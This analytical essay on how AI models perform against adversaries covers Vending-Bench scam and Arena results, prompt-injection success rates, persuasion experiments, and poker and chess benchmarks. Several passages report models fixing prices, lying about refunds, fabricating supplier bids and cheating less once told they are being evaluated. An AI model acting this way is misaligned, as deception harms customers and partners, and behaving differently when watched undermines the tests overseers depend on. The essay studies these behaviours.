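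Some suppliers try to exploit the agent by quoting unreasonable prices or using bait-and-switch tactics. Honest suppliers also charge as much as they can, so the agent has to haggle. Deliveries come late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds.

This version is only partly adversarial. The suppliers want the agent's money and can answer its emails, but an agent can also do badly by forgetting to restock. Vending-Bench Arena is closer to a contest because several agents run machines at the same location. They can undercut one another, trade or cooperate, and each is scored on its own balance.

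Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page republishes the results of the solo version, but a balance in dollars can't enter the ECI without rescaling.

### Thirty times as much money for scammers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 gives both models' final balances at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
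| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | -73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | -27% |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. Opus 4.8 also agreed to pay suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, it priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and kept the price there after sales stopped. It lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

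Forgetting may explain part of the drop. At max effort, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. Long reasoning fills up the limited text that a model can work with at once, so older material has to be condensed. This happened more than twice as often with Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs suspects that it forgot more as a result. Comparing each model at its better setting removes much of this problem. The balance then falls 47%, from $10,937 for Opus 4.7 to $5,787 for Opus 4.8. That gap is about a third smaller than the one at max effort.

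Anthropic says it trained Opus 4.7 partly for business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. It found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The new model was then easier to scam and worse at negotiating with other agents. Anthropic's explanation for the decline does not come from a controlled experiment, so other differences between the two models may have contributed.

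### General scores moved the other way

On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1. METR does not appear to have published a task horizon for either model. If five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, as on the public index, the 1.4-point gain implies that Opus 4.8's horizon is about 21% longer. A forecaster would have expected Opus 4.8 to do slightly better on Vending-Bench, but its balance was about half that of Opus 4.7.

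Opus 4.8's score on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows in a simulated company, rose from 9.9% to 15.5%, so the model had not become worse at business tasks in general. AutomationBench tasks include planted distractors, but nobody in them bargains with the model or tries to take its money.

The $5,150 drop also amounts to about six months of progress in the record balance, which has risen by about $822 a month, according to a straight line fitted by Andon Labs (R² = 0.95). The line doesn't show the drop because it is fitted only to models that beat the previous best. Someone using it could have forecast the best balance quite well and still have been badly wrong about Opus 4.8.

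Resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in an email or web page so that an agent reading it will act against its user, fell too. On one benchmark, with both models reasoning before they acted, attackers with 100 attempts had a 9.6% chance of success against Opus 4.8 and a 6.0% chance against Opus 4.7. In programming tasks, a specially trained attacker succeeded on 7.0% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 and 2.3% against Opus 4.7. But with 200 attempts, the attacker did about equally well against both (57.5% and 60.0%). Opus 4.8 was also less likely to mistake harmless text for an attack, so it may simply have treated less text of any kind as suspicious.

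However, Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 when Anthropic tested how well they could run a simulated influence campaign on social media. The test used versions of the models with less training to refuse harmful requests, and the simulated platform suspended accounts and moderated posts. Opus 4.8 met 73% and 55% of the success criteria in two scenarios, compared with 57% and 47% for Opus 4.7. Most of the gain came from coping better with obstacles such as suspensions.

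Opus 4.8 therefore got better at working around a platform's rules but worse at spotting a dishonest supplier. This would be hard to explain if handling opponents were a single ability. It fits better with the contingent world, where developers train many skills separately. However, the platform's obstacles may have been more like scripted enemies than an opponent who adapts.

### Unable, or unwilling?

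A model can earn less because it lacks the ability to find a profitable move or because it declines to make one. The training that Anthropic removed seems to have affected both.

Andon Labs had earlier seen Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview form price cartels, lie about paying refunds, and use their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these, Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. It could have lost some of its income because it behaved better. This may partly apply to haggling too, since a buyer who invents a cheaper offer from another supplier may get a discount that an honest buyer wouldn't.

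But ethics can't explain the other failures, since being honest is no reason to pay a swindler or leave the shelves empty. Honesty didn't prevent GPT-5.5 from doing well, either. In an earlier Arena test, it refunded every customer and quoted real prices to suppliers, and still made more money than Opus 4.7, which paid no refunds and invented quotes.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, was the company's most capable generally available model at the time and was willing to cheat, but it still earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about a competitor's lower price. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs, compared with four of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort setting and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena.

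Researchers could better separate ability from willingness by running Vending-Bench on the versions of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with less refusal training. If the gap between the two models nearly closed, most of it would come from unwillingness, but if it stayed the same, Opus 4.8 would probably lack the skill.

### The money came back, and so did the deception

Claude Opus 5 followed in July, eight weeks after Opus 4.8, and averaged $11,182 on the solo version, a record at the time. That was only $245 more than Opus 4.7, well within the margins of error on Andon Labs' leaderboard ($2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7), so Opus 5 had regained the earlier level without clearly passing it.

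With Opus 5, general and adversarial scores rose together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 across the board, with large gains in resistance to prompt injection. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (Willison, 2026) notes that it led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard at release, ahead of Fable 5.

If the missing skill was a separate one, eight weeks is a very short delay. In May, Anthropic had said it was working on training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest. Fable 5 was about as capable as Opus 5 but did not recover, which suggests that specific training, rather than general progress, caused Opus 5's recovery. The evidence is weak because the two models may have differed in many other ways.

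TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Its higher balance may therefore reflect a renewed willingness to act dishonestly as well as greater skill. Yet on Anthropic's automated audit, it was the company's most aligned model so far.

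Opus 5 could still be tricked. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes an Arena game in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for at least $2.15. Once they had agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol reported it to the simulated management and asked for a penalty.

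GPT-5.6 Sol won that Arena round with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000, according to TechFeed. In the solo version, Opus 5 had beaten it by $11,182 to $9,619. The same reversal happened with Opus 4.7, which earned $10,937 alone to GPT-5.5's $7,524 but lost to it in the Arena. These comparisons rest on few games, and GPT-5.6 Sol's Arena margin was small, but they suggest that success with simulated suppliers does not reliably predict success against rivals competing for customers.

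### Has it happened to other models?

OpenAI's results look much more like what a common factor would predict. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol earned $7,524, $9,619 and $14,428, so the balance rose with each generation. GPT-6 Astra, which held the record ECI until November, earned the most of all, at $15,515. General capability clearly helps on Vending-Bench. The sharp departures from the general scores are mostly Anthropic's:

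| Model | General capability | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 on Anthropic's index | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 on Anthropic's index | $2,992 (max effort) or $5,787 (high) |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic's most capable generally available model at release | Below Opus 4.7 at every effort setting |
| Opus 5 | Substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 | $11,182 |
| Fable 5.2 | ECI of 174, a record | 12th place |

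Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows what may be a smaller decline. Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, averaged $9,235 over six runs, which is $1,947 less than Opus 5 but within Opus 5's margin of error. Opus 5.5 also earned much less than GPT-6 Sol. Both deceived suppliers and neither colluded with rivals, so a refusal to deceive can't explain the gap.

Fable 5.2 is the most striking case after Opus 4.8. It set the record ECI in November 2026 but came 12th on Vending-Bench 2, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a post by Andon Labs. The model identified the test it was taking and recalled details from the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it treated this as a possible trap. Its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it haggled weakly.

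Opus 4.8 trusted suppliers too much, while Fable 5.2 seems to have trusted them too little, and both lost money. To do well against dishonest traders, a model has to tell them apart from honest ones, so training it only to be more suspicious could protect it from scams but still leave it a poor negotiator.

Fable 5.2's awareness of the test also makes its result hard to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of attempts at a programming task that offered a tempting way to do so, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 avoids profitable deception when it expects to be judged, its Vending-Bench balance could understate how much it would earn when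 dealing with real suppliers. The balance could also overstate its skill, because a published paper explains that some of the benchmark's suppliers will cheat, and real suppliers come with no such warning.

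## How do models fare when humans oppose them?

Vending-Bench has no human opponents, so its results don't show how a model would do against people. Tests that involve people differ in how freely the person can respond. They range from having a model answer questions about finished games to having it play against a person who is trying to win and can learn from earlier games. Models do well in some of these tests and badly in others, and their results don't consistently get worse as the person gets more freedom.

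The best models now match people even in unfamiliar games when they play without an opponent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

### Predicting players who have already moved

In *WGSR-Bench*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,208 questions based on recorded battles from an online wargame platform. They gave them to AI models and about 150 volunteers, who ranged from beginners to national-level players and military instructors.

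One part of the test is about understanding an opponent. In some questions, the test-taker sees some of a player's moves and must infer whether the player seeks or avoids risk and whether they prefer quick or long-term rewards. In others, the test-taker is told these traits and picks the player's most likely next action from a list.

| Part of the test | Best model | Weakest human group | Strongest human group |
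|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the battlefield from images | 58.2 (Doubao-v1) | 79.9 (all volunteers together) | – |
| Understanding the opponent | 49.1 (DeepSeek R1) | 77.9 | 85.7 |
| Planning what to do | 60.0 (GPT-4.1) | 45.0 | 92.3 |

The best of three models scored about 29 points below the weakest of three human groups at understanding opponents. DeepSeek R1 was better than that group at recognising players who pursue long-term rewards (84.0 against 72.8). But when the question described a cautious player and asked for their next action, it scored 21.9, against the group's 83.5.

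The other two parts make it less clear that models struggle with opponents in particular. The best model was also 22 points behind at reading the battlefield, which requires no insight into the opponent. At planning, GPT-4.1 beat the weakest group by 15 points, although an AI model graded those answers and may have favored the way AI models write. Different models took the three parts, so we can't compare one model's scores across them.

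The results are also old, since all these models came out before GPT-5.

### Persuading people who can answer back

In a conversation, the person being persuaded can object, ask questions or stop listening. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a randomly assigned partner for about 14 minutes on average, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human.

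The table compares the change in agreement with a control group, whose members chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The AI's average effect was larger than the estimated effect of any of the 275 people in the first two experiments.

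In the fourth experiment, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by about 21p per person compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years increased them by about 7p.

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Limiting the AI to roughly human speed and length eliminated its lead over the debaters. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variance in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Listeners could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

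A task horizon doesn't measure how many claims a model can make in 14 minutes. We also can't tell from the experiments whether generally stronger models persuade better, because the experiments were designed to compare AI with people and the main results pool models as different as ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. If he was right, persuasion is ahead of the general trend.

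But a listener who is undecided about a policy may be glad to learn more, and so want much the same thing as the persuader rather than oppose them. Listeners who started out disagreeing are more like opponents, and 48% of them ended up supporting the position after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Even so, they gained nothing by resisting, and the donors stood to lose only £1. A company negotiating a contract, or a guard deciding whether to open a door, has much stronger reasons to resist.

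Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Programs that stand in for human opponents

In poker and chess, an opponent tries to beat the model. Many researchers use a game-playing program as the opponent instead of a person, because it can play thousands of games at a known strength. Such a program responds to each move but doesn't learn the model's habits.

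*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models over 5,000 hands each of two-player Texas Hold'em against a superhuman poker program, GTO Wizard AI. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, about twice as much as a player who folds whenever possible. GPT-5.3, released two years and nine months later, lost 16, so losses halved about every 11 months on average.

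Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker championship in 2018, lost to GTO Wizard AI, the same program the models played, by 19 big blinds per 100 hands. The best general models therefore do about as well as a specialised champion from 2018. It is less clear how they compare with human professionals. Strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, but they do so against other opponents, so we can't infer from this how they would do against GTO Wizard AI.

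Some of the losses have little to do with the opponent. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they were the same suit. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cut GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to 5.7 by giving it advice that poker experts had written for each type of situation. The advice was about sound play in general and was not tailored to this opponent. Much of the models' weakness therefore seems to be in applying what they know about poker, which a model could improve without getting better at reading opponents.

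Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimated the Game Arena models' chess ratings on an outside scale by having them play Stockfish at several strengths. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives the estimates from an August 2025 event as 1686 for o3, about the level of a club player, and 1395 for Grok 4.

The February 2026 tournament included both models, so its rating gaps give rough estimates for the others. Gemini 3 Pro was 316 points above o3, which puts it at about 2000. The same method puts GPT-5.2 at about 1610 and Claude Opus 4.5 at about 910. As a check, it also puts Grok 4 at about 1450, 55 points above its earlier estimate.

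These numbers could still be wrong by hundreds of points. The scale comes from a rating list for chess programs, and the calibration is less reliable for models outside the range of the Stockfish settings. *Deep Research Report* lists estimates for o3 of 758, from a benchmark that used a low reasoning setting, and about 1200, from the former world champion Magnus Carlsen.

### A person who plays to win

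A chess player with an international rating of about 1900 has been testing new models for a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?* The player posts the moves of each game there. The model sees the position and all earlier moves, has no time limit, and loses if it tries three illegal moves.

By spring 2026 the player had beaten GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Meta's Muse Spark, and Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, in one game each. Most of the models were in trouble early. GPT-5.4 made a serious mistake on move 8, Opus 4.7 played well until it blundered a bishop on move 15, and Muse Spark lost by attempting illegal moves. The player saw little improvement from one Opus 4 model to the next. GPT-4.5, an older model, had kept its position even until move 50.

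Six games are too few to measure the models' strength precisely. Even if the models had a 39% chance of avoiding defeat in each game, they would lose all six about 5% of the time. But the results are consistent with Game Arena's estimates, which imply that a 1900-rated player should score about 84% against GPT-5.2 and over 99% against Opus 4.5. The series didn't include Gemini 3 Pro, which would be a slight favourite against such a player on the same estimates.

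Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, would test negotiation as well as planning. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that models with higher Chatbot Arena scores also played it better, but did not show how they would do against people. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared models' messages with those from 4,000 games between humans, but did not have the models play. Meta's Cicero reached human level in 2022, but it combined a language model with a planning system built for the game, so its result doesn't show how well a model would play on general capability alone.

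### Is there a lag?

The next table lists these results beside the models' task horizons. DeepSeek R1, GPT-4.1 and o3 came out before GPT-5, so GPT-5's horizon serves as an upper limit for them.

| Task | Date | Model | Task horizon | Human level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding wargame opponents | June 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Under 2 h 17 min | Below the weakest group |
| Planning in wargames | June 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Under 2 h 17 min | Above average players, below experts |
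| Chess against programs | August 2025 | o3 | Under 2 h 17 min | Club player (about 1690) |
| Chess, estimated from rating gaps | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 h (estimated from its ECI) | Strong club player (about 2000) |
| Chess, estimated from rating gaps | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | Weak amateur (about 910) |
| Chess against a person | Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | Lost to a player rated about 1900 |
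| Poker against a program | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | Unknown; lost 20 big blinds per 100 hands |
| Persuasion on policy | From October 2025 | Six models | Varied | Above elite debaters |
| Raising donations | By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | Above professional canvassers |

The table doesn't establish either a constant lag or a growing one, because it has only nine rows and each kind of task measures human level on a different scale. The rows for Opus 4.6 are the most informative because they compare the same model across tasks. With a horizon of about 12 hours, it raised three times as much money as professional fundraisers but lost at chess to a good amateur. A forecaster who knew only its horizon could not have predicted both results.

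Chess alone shows a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 have almost the same horizon, but their chess ratings are more than 1,000 points apart. Part of this mismatch could come from error in Gemini's horizon, which was estimated from its ECI. The same method put Opus 4.5 at only 2.6 hours. But an error of that size can't plausibly explain the chess gap, especially as o3, an older model, was also far ahead of Opus 4.5 in chess.

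The best evidence on pace comes from successive models by one developer. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about two and a half times, while poker losses went from 22.3 to 20.4 big blinds per 100 hands, a change much smaller than the margins of error. Opus 4.7 lost 17.0, so there may be slow progress. In chess, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a large improvement from the Gemini 2.5 models to the Gemini 3 models, whereas the Manifold player saw flat results from Anthropic's models. The gap with humans seems to close at different speeds for different developers, as we would expect if progress in chess depends partly on what each developer trains for.

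### How well did the humans know the model?

Most of these tests overstate how well the AI performs against humans, because the humans had little chance to study it. The wargame players had finished their games before any model answered a question about them. The listeners in the persuasion experiments talked only briefly with the AI and didn't know it was one.

The debaters are a partial exception, because knowing the AI better did not help them much. After losing to it, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. In an analysis that combined both experiments, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. However, the debaters were learning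 to imitate the AI, and in the experiments they were never in the same conversation as it, so they could not challenge its false claims as it made them.

The chess player had more freedom to use what they learned. All six games began with the same two moves by each side, so the player could return to familiar positions while each model started afresh. This may have helped, although the models' early blunders suggest that the player seldom needed that help. The Go expert who beat KataGo had a greater advantage because they had learned a trick from an attacker trained against the program.

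A prepared poker player could probably also win more from the models than GTO Wizard AI does. When its opponent opens the betting, GPT-5.3 raises again only with its very best hands. A person who noticed this could fold most hands to that raise and lose very little. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to individual opponents, so it keeps playing as if the raise might be a bluff. Provost and colleagues think this predictability probably makes the models highly exploitable, and the losses they measured don't include the extra amount a prepared player could win.
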